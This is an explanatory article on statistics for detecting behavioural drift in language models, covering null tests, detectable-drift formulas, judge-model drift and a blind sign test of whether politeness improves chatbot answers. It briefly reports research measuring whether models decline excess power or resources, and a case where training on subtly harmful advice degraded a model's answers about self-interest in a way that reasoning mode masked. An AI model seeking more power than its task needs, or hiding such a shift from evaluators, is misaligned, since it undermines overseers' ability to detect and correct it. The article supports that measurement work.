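A language model's replies vary even when the model hasn't changed. A null test measures this variation by comparing two samples from the same model under the same conditions. Any difference between them must be noise, so researchers can use its size to judge whether a later difference is large enough to count as drift.

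*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied this test to 40 combinations of models and settings. In each combination, the model answered the same questions twice, and another model classified the answers. One set of questions tested whether the model would decline more power or resources than its task required. The share of answers in which it declined typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two rounds. The difference looked statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance at a 5% threshold.

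Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time:

$$\text{minimum detectable drift} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{standard error} = 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions.

The test used 30 questions, each in six wordings. It could detect a drift of about 3 points in the open model Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the model's answers varied more, and the smallest detectable drift was at least 6.5 points. A result of "no change" therefore means only that any change was probably too small for the test to detect.

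The reasoning setting can also hide a real change. Kaplan trained Qwen on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, its share of acceptable answers about self-interest was 30.4 points lower than that of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the gap was 1.2 points, which was within the noise. Comparisons of a model before and after an update therefore need the same reasoning setting both times. The default can change, as Anthropic's March 2026 change to Claude Code shows.

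A null test also helps interpret the comparison of GPT-4's versions. Kaplan reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version gave different answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when they repeated questions. On a task of counting numbers with a special property, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June. Random variation is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

Repeating a test can still mislead if something else changes. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o as a judge and found a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026, but none in eight runs in June. Liu attributed this to an unannounced update, although the model's name referred to a fixed version. But Liu accessed GPT-4o through an outside service, and the effect returned later in June when a different service was used. A fault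 in the first service could explain the missing effect just as well.

When a language model does the judging, the developer may update the judge too. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and having the judge rescore them regularly. Changes to the product cannot affect these stored answers, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly identified the change in all 60 runs.

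Li also tested the common practice of rerunning an ordinary significance test each time a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed, because each extra test can come out significant by chance. A user who wonders after every conversation whether the model has got worse runs the same risk of a false alarm.

### A blind test of one user's claim

Suppose a user says that a chatbot gives better answers when they are kind to it. They could test this with the help of two other people, an assistant and a judge:

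1. The user writes 40 different requests, each in a kind and a neutral version. Both versions contain the same task and details. The neutral one also includes an unemotional sentence as long as the kind one, so the versions have about the same length.
2. The user sends each of the 80 messages in a new chat, with memory and custom instructions off and the same model and reasoning setting. They send the messages in random order so that an update partway through would not mainly affect one tone.
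3. The assistant removes phrases that reveal the user's tone, such as "thank you for your kind words", and follows the same rules for every reply.
4. The assistant shuffles the pairs and tosses a coin to decide which reply in each pair comes first.
5. The judge, who does not know which message produced which reply, picks the better answer in each pair. The user and judge agree beforehand on what "better" means, and the judge cannot declare a tie.

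They could first run a null test by sending the neutral version of each request twice and labelling one of the replies "kind" before the assistant edits them. If the replies labelled "kind" won much more than half the time, the procedure would probably be at fault. For example, the assistant might be editing those replies more carefully.

For the real test, a sign test gives the probability of at least 27 wins for either tone if tone made no difference:

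$$p = 2 \times \frac{\sum_{k=27}^{40} \binom{40}{k}}{2^{40}} \approx 0.038$$

The kind version has to win at least 27 of the 40 pairs for a two-sided p-value below 0.05, because with 26 wins p is about 0.081.

Forty pairs are enough to detect a strong effect, but the test would usually miss a weaker one. If the judge would prefer the answer to the kind message 75% of the time, the test has about a 90% chance of detecting that preference. If the true preference is 60%, the chance is about 21%. A significant result in favour of kindness needs at least 27 wins, or 67.5% of the pairs, so it would exaggerate a true preference of 60%.

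The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference is approximately:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

The numerator allows for chance variation, first if tone has no effect and then if the true preference is 60%. The denominator is the difference the test has to detect.

To test whether kindness makes replies warmer, the assistant should remove only direct references to the user's tone, because removing all warmth would remove the effect. Testing whether kindness works gradually requires a scripted conversation before each final request. With ten earlier messages in each of 388 conversations, the user would have to send 4,268 messages, including the final requests. Software could send them through an API, but the results might not apply to the website, because GPT-4o behaved quite differently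 there than through the API in the delusion audit.
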